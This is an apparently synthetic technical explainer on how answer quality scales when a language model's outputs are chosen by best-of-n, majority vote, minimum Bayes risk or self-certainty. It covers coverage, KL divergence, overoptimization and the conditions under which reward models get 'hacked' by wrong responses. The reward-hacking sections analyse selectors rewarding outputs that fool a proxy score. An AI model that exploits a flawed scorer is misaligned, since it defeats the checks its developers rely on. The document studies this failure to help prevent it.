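# How selection without a reward model scales with the number of samples

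## Drawing many responses and choosing one

Repeated sampling can improve a language model's output without retraining the model. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to probabilities computed from the text so far. The same question therefore tends to produce a different response each time, and some responses are better than others. A developer can draw several responses to one prompt, use a rule to choose one, and show the user only that one. Each additional response takes more computation, so developers need to know how many are worth drawing.

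The *policy* is the language model that produces the samples, treated as a probability distribution over all its possible responses to a prompt. The number of responses drawn for one prompt is n. In the basic setup, these responses are drawn independently with the same settings. The *selector* is the rule that picks one of them.

The *true quality* of a response is how well it does what the user wants. This means correctness for a mathematics problem, and roughly what a careful reader would think of the response for a summary. The selector cannot measure true quality when it has to choose, so it computes a *proxy score* for each response and returns the one with the highest score.

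Researchers who want to plot true quality against n have a milder version of the same problem, because they often need a stand-in for true quality too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found it too expensive to collect enough human judgments, so they used one large scoring network in place of human judges and smaller ones as the proxy. Test suites for code seem more reliable but also have flaws. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, had tests that could both pass and fail the same code.

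### Coverage and selected accuracy

Suppose a policy gets a certain question right 30% of the time. The chance that ten samples are all wrong is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one is right is about 97%. *Coverage*, which many papers call pass@n, is the share of questions on which at least one of the n samples is correct. For a single question, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the chance that one sample is correct.

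The user still gets only one response. A selector that picks at random returns the right answer 30% of the time at any n, and other selectors can do worse. If the other 70% of samples all give the same wrong answer, the most common answer among ten samples is correct in only about 10% of cases (with ties broken by a coin toss), while coverage is still 97%. *Selected accuracy*, the share of questions on which the returned response is correct, can never exceed coverage but can fall far below it.

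The coverage formula also overestimates coverage on a benchmark when applied to the average success rate. Suppose the policy solves half the questions 60% of the time and the other half never. The average is again 30%, but ten samples give a coverage of 50%, and more samples will not raise it. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that any spread in difficulty pulls coverage below what the formula predicts from the average.

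Brown and colleagues measured how large the gap between coverage and selection accuracy can become. They drew 10,000 responses per question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 questions from MATH, a set of fairly hard mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, so about twenty more questions had a correct answer among their samples. The largest gain by any selector over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more question for which it returned a correct answer.

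A model that guesses 10,000 times on such problems will hit some answers by accident, but most of the coverage on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, seems to come from valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K responses and judged over 90% of it valid. Among questions that the model solved at most a tenth of the time, 11 of 15 responses were judged valid. Three of the other four were to a single question whose official answer was wrong. Brown and colleagues did not check MATH, where guessing might account for more of the coverage.

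Newer models leave a smaller gap between how often the most common answer is right and how often at least one response is right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, drew 16 responses per question from three open reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) on 150 recent competition problems. The most common answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one response was right in 87.7%. When the most common answer was wrong, another response was right 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%). In the remaining cases, no response was right, so no selection method could have helped.

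A reliable checker closes the gap between how often at least one sample is correct and how often the chosen sample is. On SWE-bench Lite, where unit tests check the answers, an open model solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. Most uses of a language model have no such checker, so how often the user gets a correct answer also depends on how well the selector picks one from the samples.

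### Four selectors

In best-of-n with a reward model, the reward model, a separately trained network, scores each of the n responses, and the selector returns the one with the highest score. The reward model is usually trained on examples of which of two responses a person preferred.

Majority vote takes the final answer from each response and returns the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method for responses sampled from a language model on reasoning problems. The method works only when one can tell whether two answers are the same.

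Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection compares each response with the others using a *utility metric*, a function that scores how similar two texts are. It returns the response with the highest average similarity, which *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes as the most central point of the sample.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) proposed self-certainty in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. It uses the probabilities the policy computed while writing each response. At each token, it measures how far the distribution over possible next tokens is from uniform, and the selector returns the response with the highest average across its tokens.

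### What "without a reward model" leaves in

One reason to select without a reward model is to save money. Kang and colleagues point out that a reward model often needs as many parameters as the language model it scores, and that its scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data. Majority vote and self-certainty need no extra training or second network.

These methods still maximize a score. Majority vote maximizes the number of samples that share a final answer. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show that it is a special case of MBR, with a utility metric that gives 1 when two final answers match and 0 when they do not. Self-certainty maximizes a confidence score, and Kang and colleagues warn that samples with spuriously high confidence can skew the choice.

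MBR's utility metric can be simple word overlap, but it can also be a trained network, in which case MBR avoids a reward model in little more than name. Bertsch and colleagues collect evidence from machine translation that MBR reproduces the faults of its metric. With COMET, a trained metric of translation quality, it makes more mistakes in names and numbers, because COMET is not sensitive enough to them. In another study they cite, human readers did not prefer the MBR setting with the best metric score. The number of comparisons MBR needs also grows with the square of the number of samples, which *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) describes as a serious bottleneck.

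It is more useful to distinguish selection methods by whether a response's score depends on the other samples. Reward models and self-certainty score each response independently, so a single outlier with a very high score can win. Majority vote and MBR favor responses that agree with other samples. Under majority vote, a wrong answer that appears once in a thousand samples gets only one vote, however persuasive it is, but a wrong answer that the policy gives often can still win.

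### The shapes a quality curve can take

The curve of true quality against n, usually plotted with n on a logarithmic scale, has one of five shapes. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that for best-of-n, under fairly mild conditions, expected true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It can therefore rise, fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise. I list the plateau as a fifth shape because it is so common in practice.

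| Shape | First extra samples | Large n | Name used by Khalaf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | better | still better | monotonic improvement |
| Plateau | better | no change | none |
| Peak, then decline | better | worse | reward hacking |
| Dip, then recovery | worse | better | reward grokking |
| Steady fall | worse | still worse | immediate decline |

Gao and colleagues call the decline after a peak *overoptimization*: stronger selection on the proxy score lowers true quality.

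The left end of the curve is easy to calculate for questions with right and wrong answers. When the earlier policy that is right 30% of the time draws two samples, both are right in 9% of cases and both are wrong in 49%, and the selector makes no difference in either case. The other 42% are mixed pairs. If the score ranks the right response above the wrong one in 80% of mixed pairs, accuracy rises from 30% to 42.6%. If it does so in only 40% of them, accuracy falls to 25.8%. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that the break-even point is one half for any policy.

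At the right end of the curve, where n is large, only the highest-scoring responses matter, and a score that ranks ordinary pairs well may rank these badly. Even a curve that reaches 100% can approach it slowly. With a perfect checker, the chance of returning a wrong answer in the 30% example halves about every two samples. Yano and colleagues show that an imperfect selector's error can shrink far more slowly, as a power of n.

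A published curve that stops at n = 64 may peak and then fall at larger n. Gao and colleagues fitted their curves on data up to n = 1,000, then sampled up to 60,000 to test the predictions; few others have sampled that far. The proof that a curve turns at most once applies to a single question, not to an average over many, because curves that turn at different points can average to almost any shape. Selection by reward model does not always produce a peak. In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, its curve flattened at around 100 samples, much as the curve for majority vote did.

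### Measuring how hard a selector selects

The number of samples is a poor measure of how strongly a selector selects, because picking at random from a thousand responses applies no selection. Researchers therefore use *selection pressure*, which is how far the selector moves the returned responses away from what the policy would have produced by itself. They usually measure it by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate this, they divide each response's probability with the selector by its probability without it, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average over the responses that the selector returns. The result is in nats, and it is zero when the selector changes nothing.

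Suppose the policy gives only two responses, A and B, equally often, and the selector draws two samples and returns A if either sample is A. It returns B only when both samples are B, which happens 25% of the time. Selection makes A 1.5 times as likely, up from 50% to 75%, and B half as likely. The KL divergence is 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.13 nats.

When no two responses tie, best-of-n's KL divergence from the model's original distribution is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. (In the example, two copies of A do tie, so the formula's 0.19 is too high.) The formula gives 1.4 nats at n = 10, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000, so the divergence grows much more slowly than the number of samples.

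That formula doesn't include the proxy score, so a selector that returns the longest of 100 responses produces the same KL divergence as one that returns the response with the highest reward-model score. KL divergence measures how far the distribution of responses moves, whether or not the responses improve. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning required far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, and they warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between different methods. The same caution applies to comparing selectors.

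### When the curve does not fall

The published curves for majority vote, MBR and self-certainty mostly rise and flatten, while those for reward models quite often turn down. The scores behind the first three may be harder to exploit, meaning that few responses score high without being good. But a curve that never falls isn't enough to show this, because picking responses at random also produces one, even though random scores are unrelated to quality.

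An average can also stay level while accuracy falls on many questions. If majority vote goes from 60% to 100% on half the questions of a benchmark and from 40% to zero on the other half, the overall figure is 50% at both ends. This case is realistic, since Bay and Yearick prove that the accuracy of the vote goes to zero as n grows on any question where the policy's single most common answer is wrong. A curve that does not fall could therefore mean that the score is safe from exploitation, that the selection is too weak to do damage, or that the average hides the losses.

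## Why best-of-n with a reward model can rise and then fall

Best-of-n with a reward model provides the clearest cases of quality rising and then falling as n grows. The expected proxy score of the returned response never falls with n, because adding a sample never lowers the highest score in the set. Overoptimization is any range of n where the expected proxy score rises while expected true quality falls. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses much the same definition. On a plateau, the proxy score also keeps rising, but true quality stays level.

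Overoptimization means that true quality falls as n grows, even though the proxy score keeps rising. A growing gap between the two isn't enough. If the proxy score rises by two points and quality by one, the score overstates the gain, but the extra samples still help. Quality also doesn't have to fall below its starting level, so a selector can be well past its peak at n = 1,000 and still return better responses than a single sample would.

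Small declines are hard to tell from plateaus, because on a set of 128 questions, one fewer correct answer lowers accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n takes only a few steps to derive. Rank every response the policy could give by its proxy score, and let u be the share of the policy's samples that score no higher than a given response. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest of n samples, u is below some value t only if all n samples are below it, which happens with probability tⁿ. The probability density of u is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, where for a single sample it was 1. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the returned responses, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so

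KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and 8.21 nats at n = 10,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound when the same response can come up twice. They also show that it exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely response. At n = 100, the formula is therefore within 0.01 nats of that value if no response has a probability above about one in two million. Responses several paragraphs long will usually meet that condition, but one-word answers won't.

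The formula also grows without limit, but the true divergence can't if the policy has a fixed chance of giving the top-scored response. With enough samples, the selector returns that response almost every time, and the divergence levels off at ln(1/ε), where ε is the policy's probability of giving it. Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for a policy with two equally likely responses, like the earlier one. If ε is 1%, the limit is 4.6 nats, just over half the formula's value at n = 10,000.

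They also show that the returned response outscores a fresh sample from the policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 91% at n = 10 and 99% at n = 100. Beyond 100 samples or so, the selector is mostly choosing among responses that already score in the top 1%, so the result depends on how well the reward model ranks those.

### The first measured declines

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, gave an early report of a decline. Its verifier was a reward model that estimated the probability that a solution was correct. The verifier was trained on 100 solutions to each training problem, sampled from a fine-tuned GPT-3 and labeled by final answer alone, so some solutions labeled correct had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

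Cobbe and colleagues found that with a verifier of 6 billion parameters, accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per test problem and then started to fall. They suggest that a longer search eventually turns up solutions that fool the verifier. Letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer worked better than using only the top-ranked one. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200.

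Gao and colleagues measured the decline systematically. In place of human judgment, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they ran best-of-n with each proxy on a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and tracked the gold score of the selected responses.

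In every case the gold score rose and then fell, and one formula fitted the curves well:

gold score gain = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the curve bends down. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL of the peak because KL is the square of d.

Because KL grows so slowly with n, the gain declines slowly as n increases. Suppose the gain peaks at 4 nats, which is about 150 samples. Under the formula, about two thirds of the peak gain remains at 10 nats, or 60,000 samples, and the gain falls to zero at about 24 million samples.

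Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so the gold score declined less under heavy selection. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, selection improved the gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same KL.

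Because the gold standard is itself a reward model, these curves show where the scores of two reward models begin to diverge. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models tend to be correlated, so the results may not hold for human judgment.

They also consider whether random error in the proxy could explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus noise unrelated to the response's quality, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Selection then partly favors responses whose noise happens to be high. If the noise varies as much as the true score, each extra point of proxy score adds only half a point of true quality on average. The average gain is always positive, so this kind of noise can slow the rise but can't cause a fall.

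Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

### More preference data raises the peak slowly

Aouad and colleagues repeated this design with current models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested it on 128 prompts, with up to 8,192 responses to each.

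Their theory puts two limits on the gain from selection when true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K nats, the gain can't exceed σ√(2K), even with a perfect reward model. This agrees with the early part of Gao's curves, where quality rises in proportion to √KL. The other limit comes from the amount of training data. In their model, M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, and the selector can do no better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt, so the gain is at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)), where p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt.

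The smaller of the two limits applies, so increasing the KL budget stops helping once K reaches roughly ln(pM). For best-of-n, the useful number of samples should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. By itself, the theory predicts a plateau after that point. Aouad and colleagues warn that using more KL than the data supports risks overoptimization, but their law doesn't predict how far quality would fall.

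In the experiments, the height of the peak grew with √(ln M), as predicted. For the smallest proxy, a line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while a line in M explained only 57.1%. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. More preference data evidently helps, but a developer who wants a much higher peak will need far more of it.

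### The highest correct score against the highest wrong score

Yano and colleagues explain the decline for questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n returns a correct response exactly when the highest-scored correct response outscores the highest-scored wrong one. If the policy is right with probability p, best-of-n therefore compares the top score among about pn correct responses with the top score among about (1 − p)n wrong ones.

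A second sample helps if a correct response outscores a wrong one more than half the time. For normally distributed scores, this requires correct responses to have the higher mean. With many samples, the highest score in each group, correct and wrong, comes from far out in that group's upper tail. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ lies near μ + σ√(2 ln m). As m grows, the σ term keeps growing while μ stays fixed, so the group with the larger spread eventually contains the highest-scoring response, however low its mean.

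Means and spreads can combine in four ways, and each gives one of the four shapes that Khalaf and colleagues listed:

| Higher mean score | Larger spread | First extra samples | Accuracy at very large n | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | better | approaches 100% | steady rise |
| correct | wrong | better | approaches 0% | peak, then decline |
| wrong | correct | worse | approaches 100% | dip, then recovery |
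| wrong | wrong | worse | approaches 0% | steady fall |

Overoptimization follows an initial gain when correct responses score higher on average but the scores of wrong responses vary more. This fits with what Gao and colleagues say about noise. If noise affects all responses equally, correct and wrong responses have the same spread of scores, and selection favors the group with the higher mean at any n. Performance eventually falls only if the reward model's scores are more erratic for wrong responses.

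A true plateau at large n is rare in this account. With normally distributed scores, it occurs only if correct and wrong responses have exactly the same distribution, in which case selection does no better than chance. Plateaus are easier to get with other distributions. If both upper tails shrink exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of correct to wrong responses stays fixed among the highest scores, so accuracy levels off. For example, if the tails shrink by a factor of e per unit of score and correct responses have a one-unit lead, a policy that is right 30% of the time could level off at 54%.

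Some earlier work attributes the fall to heavy tails, which make extreme scores more common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), as cited by Yano and colleagues, argue that a reward model's errors dominate at high scores, especially when tails are heavy. Yano and colleagues reply that correct and wrong responses have to be considered separately, because a heavy tail does no harm if it consists mostly of correct responses.

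### When the decline begins

To estimate when wrong responses take over, Yano and colleagues set the two typical top scores equal. For large n, the logarithms of pn and (1 − p)n are both close to ln n, so the condition is

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n),

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. Solving for n gives

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

Because the ratio is squared inside an exponential, small changes in spread can change n* by orders of magnitude. With a mean gap of 1 and a spread of 1 for correct responses, n* is about 7 when wrong responses have a spread of 1.5, about 259 when their spread is 1.3, and about 270,000 when it is 1.2.

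Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale for the crossover and not the exact optimum, and the difference can be very large. To find the actual peak, one can calculate how likely a response with a given score is to be correct, then average this over the scores that the winner might have. For a policy that is right 30% of the time, this gives approximately:

| Spread of wrong scores | n* | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at n = 10,000 |
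|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 44%, near n = 6 | 2% |
| 1.3 | 259 | 51%, near n = 20 | 24% |
| 1.2 | 270,000 | 61%, near n = 130 | 53% |
| 1.1 | 5 × 10²¹ | 83%, near n = 2 million | 82% |

Yano and colleagues found that n* agreed well with the best n in their own simulations. The two also agree in the first row of the table, but at a spread of 1.2, accuracy peaks at an n about 2,000 times smaller than n*. Accuracy starts to fall once the winning score is usually above the level at which a response is most likely to be correct, and this happens well before the highest wrong score reaches the highest correct one.

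At a spread of 1.2, accuracy slips only from 61% to 59% between 130 and 1,000 samples, which would look like a plateau in most experiments. At 1.1, the peak lies far beyond the 60,000 samples Gao and colleagues drew. Accuracy on such a question eventually goes to zero, but someone who saw it still rising at n = 10,000 could easily conclude that the reward model was safe.

### Tests on current reward models

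Yano and colleagues tested these ideas on the samples that Brown and colleagues had published, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a policy. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH and two other benchmarks, one of formal proofs and one of programming. They scored the responses with six reward models from near the top of RewardBench 2, a public ranking. For four of these they report accuracy up to n = 8,192, both over all cases and over the cases where they found reward hacking:

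| Reward model | All cases, n = 32 | All cases, n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 32 | Hacking cases, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork-V2, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork-V2, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Overall accuracy never fell for any of the four reward models, and it was still rising slightly at the last doubling of n. But these averages don't show the losses on the hacking cases, where accuracy fell by between 7 and 13 percentage points over the same range. With the two smaller Skywork models, accuracy on these cases first rose slightly and peaked at a few hundred samples. The plateau that Brown and colleagues found with reward models may hide similar losses.

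The last column shows cases of reward hacking, so a drop there is no surprise. The evidence that accuracy falls on some problems is good, but the exact size of the drop is less reliable. With only 10,000 responses to draw from, the result at n = 8,192 depends heavily on the few top-scored responses to each problem. If the highest-scored response is wrong, measured accuracy on that problem will be close to zero, even if another 10,000 responses would have had a correct one on top.

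Average accuracy kept rising, although the theory seems to predict much more decline. Correct responses had the higher mean score in 89% of instances, and in 71% they also had the smaller spread, which is the condition for accuracy to peak and then decline.

Part of the explanation may be that many of the declines begin beyond 8,192 samples. For MATH problems answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yano and colleagues' average means and variances for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model give an n* in the tens of thousands. Their averages for another reward model, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, give an n* of about 4. The calculation is crude because averages hide differences between problems, but it fits the finding that reward hacking was especially common with RAMO.

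The 71% figure probably also overstates the danger. A reward model that gives some wrong responses very low scores increases the spread of their scores without making any of them more likely to be selected. This seems to have happened on GSM8K, where the scores of wrong responses had a longer tail on the low side for all six reward models. The normal distribution is also often a poor fit. On MATH problems answered by Pythia-12B, an older open model, the scores of wrong responses passed a standard test for normality on only 5% of problems with RAMO and on 45% with a Skywork model based on Llama.

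### Stopping before the decline

Yano and colleagues use n* to decide when to stop sampling. Because the responses aren't labeled as correct or incorrect, they fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores seen so far and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct responses. If the curve with the lower mean is wider, they calculate n* and stop once they have drawn that many samples. They always draw at least 32 samples.

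With a budget of 8,192, the rule reduced sampling by between 21% and 32% for the four reward models in the table, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy improved most for the Llama-based model, from 34.3% to 35.0%.

The rule can fail when incorrect responses have the higher mean score but correct responses have the larger spread. Accuracy then falls and recovers, so stopping early misses the recovery. This happened in 1.4% of instances. Requiring the means to differ by at least 1 lowers the figure to 0.4%, but the rule then misses some declines it would otherwise catch.

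On the hacking cases, the rule prevented only part of the loss. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy on these cases was 15.8% at 32 samples. At the full budget, it fell to 3.7% without the rule and to 7.9% with it. One likely reason is that n* tends to come after the peak, so a rule that waits for n* often stops too late.

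## How majority vote converges on the most common answer

Majority vote returns the most common final answer and ignores the rest of each response. Its behavior at large n is easier to predict than a reward model's because it depends only on how often the policy gives each answer. Despite the name, the winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes.

### Why the vote settles on one answer

The proof compares the policy's most common answer with one rival at a time. Let p1 be the probability that a sample gives the most common answer and p2 the probability that it gives the rival, with p1 larger than p2. Each sample scores +1 if it gives the most common answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise, so the most common answer has more votes than the rival whenever the total score is positive. The expected score per sample is p1 − p2, which is positive. By the law of large numbers,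 the average score converges to this value as the number of samples grows, so the most common answer eventually gets more votes than the rival.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows how fast this happens:

chance that the rival is level or ahead ≤ exp(−n(p1 − p2)²/2).

The chance that any rival is level or ahead is at most the sum of these bounds, which goes to zero. If there are infinitely many possible answers, we can group the rarest into a single rival whose total probability is still below p1. The same argument then works because the number of rivals is finite.

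As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the vote on any one question tends to 1 if the policy's most common answer is correct and to 0 if it is wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows that if a correct and a wrong answer are exactly tied as the most probable, each wins half the time in the limit.

As the number of samples n grows, majority-vote accuracy averaged over a benchmark approaches the *modal-hit rate*, the share of questions on which the policy's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this rate the modal ceiling, since it doesn't depend on n. The name is slightly misleading, because accuracy can be above the modal-hit rate at small n and fall toward it.

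The proof assumes that the samples are independent given the prompt. Bay and Yearick checked this on five separate sampling runs over the same problems, and each problem's success rate varied little more between runs than chance would produce. The assumption is less safe when responses share part of their reasoning, for example because they branch from the same partial solution. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) warns that a vote over correlated samples may only identify the most common answer given the reasoning already sampled, which may differ from the policy's most common answer overall.

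The modal-hit rate also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the policy picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, every response is the same and voting can't help. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that as temperature rose, single samples became less accurate but the converged vote became more accurate, often peaking near 1. With few samples, a lower temperature worked better. A developer who tunes the temperature for single responses may therefore get a lower plateau than necessary.

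### How many samples the vote needs

The vote settles quickly when one answer is far ahead and slowly when the top two are close. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, which introduced Google's Minerva models, derived a rough sample size. They put a margin of two standard errors around the observed share of each of the top two answers and asked when the margins stop overlapping. With p2 now standing for the second most common answer, this requires

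n ≥ 4(√(p1(1 − p1)) + √(p2(1 − p2)))² / (p1 − p2)².

The printed formula omits the square in the numerator. The numerator is never more than 4, so by this rule 4/(p1 − p2)² samples are always enough. That is 64 samples for a gap of 25 percentage points, 400 for a gap of 10 points, and 40,000 for a gap of 1 point.

The simple formula overestimates how many samples are needed. If there are only two answers, with probabilities of 55% and 45%, a vote of 400 samples picks the less common one only about 2% of the time. The overestimate is larger when both leading answers are rare. For answers with probabilities of 10% and 5%, the simple formula gives 1,600 samples, while the full one gives about 430.

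The square in the sample requirement is unavoidable. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that with fewer than 1/(p1 − p2)² samples, the vote still fails on some questions with a probability that doesn't shrink as the gap narrows. It also proves that best-of-n can succeed with a number of samples proportional to 1/(p1 − p2). Best-of-n needs fewer samples because a single correct answer is enough if the selector can recognize it, while majority vote needs enough samples to show which of two answers is more frequent.

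In practice, nobody knows p1 and p2 in advance. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, give a rule that decides during sampling when the leader is safe. After each sample, it tests whether the leading answer is significantly ahead of the runner-up, and also whether it is ahead of all the remaining answers combined. The tests stay valid however often one checks them, so the chance of stopping on an answer that isn't the policy's most common one stays below a chosen level ε. The average number of samples is roughly

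2(p1 + p2)/(p1 − p2)² × ln(1/ε).

For the 55% and 45% example, with ε at 5%, this comes to about 600 samples. That is more than the 400 given by the Minerva rule, partly because the stopping rule has to work when the gap is unknown.

The second test works poorly when answers are widely scattered. A leader with 10% of the samples can't pass it if the runner-up has 5% and the other 85% is spread over many rare answers, although that leader would win a large enough vote. In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) developed a test whose required number of samples doesn't grow with the number of possible answers, and they report better results in such cases. Their test requires the user to name the answer in advance.

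These certificates guarantee only that an answer is the policy's most common one, which Ota and colleagues distinguish from being correct. If the policy gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, either test will certify it quickly.

A developer can also save samples without a strict guarantee. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) keep sampling until there is enough evidence that the leading answer is the one the model gives most often. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, this method used an average of about 10 samples per question on MATH-500 (500 problems taken from MATH) and was as accurate as drawing 100 samples for every question. The savings come from easy questions, where a handful of samples agree.

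### A decline without a reward model

Convergence on each question doesn't stop the average from falling. Suppose every question has two possible answers. On half the questions, which I will call easy, a sample is correct 90% of the time, and on the other half it is correct 45% of the time. The binomial distribution gives the accuracy of the vote:

| n | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
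|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 42.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 40.7% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 39.2% | 69.4% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 30.6% | 65.3% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 15.6% | 57.8% |
| no limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The average accuracy of majority voting rises by about two points to a peak at five samples, then falls. From 15 samples on, voting does worse than a single sample. Coverage meanwhile approaches 100%, because even the hard questions get a correct answer within the first few samples.

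The peak occurs because the gains on easy questions shrink faster than the losses on hard ones. Going from one sample to three gains 7.2 points on the easy questions and loses 2.5 on the hard ones, while going from five to seven gains only 0.6 and loses 1.5. With two possible answers and a success rate of p, the change in accuracy from each extra pair of samples is eventually about 4p(1 − p) times the change from the previous pair. That factor is 0.36 for the easy questions and 0.99 for the hard ones, so the gains soon become negligible while the losses continue for hundreds of samples.

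At large n, the slope of the average accuracy curve depends on the questions where the policy's top two answers are nearly tied. The curve keeps rising if the correct answer is slightly more likely on most of these questions, and falls if a wrong answer is. If the two kinds of question roughly balance, the curve is flat even though accuracy is still changing on individual questions.

*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reported this kind of decline in practice. Accuracy often rose and then fell as the number of model calls increased, both for a plain vote and for one that filters the answers first. More calls helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. The paper also gives the conditions under which accuracy peaks on a mix of easy and hard questions, and a way to estimate the best number of calls from a small set of questions.

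On the hard questions in the example, the vote identifies the policy's most common answer more reliably as the number of samples grows, but that answer is wrong. A reward model can fail differently, by selecting a response that the policy almost never gives. A correct answer that isn't the most common one has a probability of at most one half, so moving from one sample to a majority vote over many can lower accuracy by at most 50 percentage points on any question.

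### How a correct answer can win with less than half the votes

With more than two possible answers, majority vote can pick the correct one even if the policy is wrong most of the time. Suppose the earlier policy that is right 30% of the time spreads its errors evenly over 14 wrong answers instead of always making the same error. Each wrong answer then has a probability of only 5%, so the correct answer leads each of them by 25 percentage points and wins almost every vote once n is large.

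Lewkowycz and colleagues suggest that voting works on mathematics because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and few ways to get it right. A correct answer with the same probability is less likely to win the vote on a multiple-choice question, where wrong answers are split among fewer options. With four options, the most common answer has a probability of at least 25%, so a correct answer below that level cannot win a large vote.

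The share of questions that the policy solves more than half the time is therefore a lower bound on the modal-hit rate. The true rate can be further above this bound when the wrong answers are spread across many different values.

### Where measured curves flatten

Bay and Yearick measured these quantities on sampling logs published by others. The more informative set has 256 responses to each MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. A single sample was correct about 27% of the time. Majority vote accuracy rose to 45% by about 64 samples and changed little after that, while coverage rose to 88%.

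The model answered only 20% of the problems correctly in more than half of its samples, so more than half of the accuracy at the plateau came from problems where most samples were wrong but the errors were scattered across different answers. The answers still clustered, and on the median problem the 256 samples were as concentrated as if the model had chosen evenly among about 13 answers.

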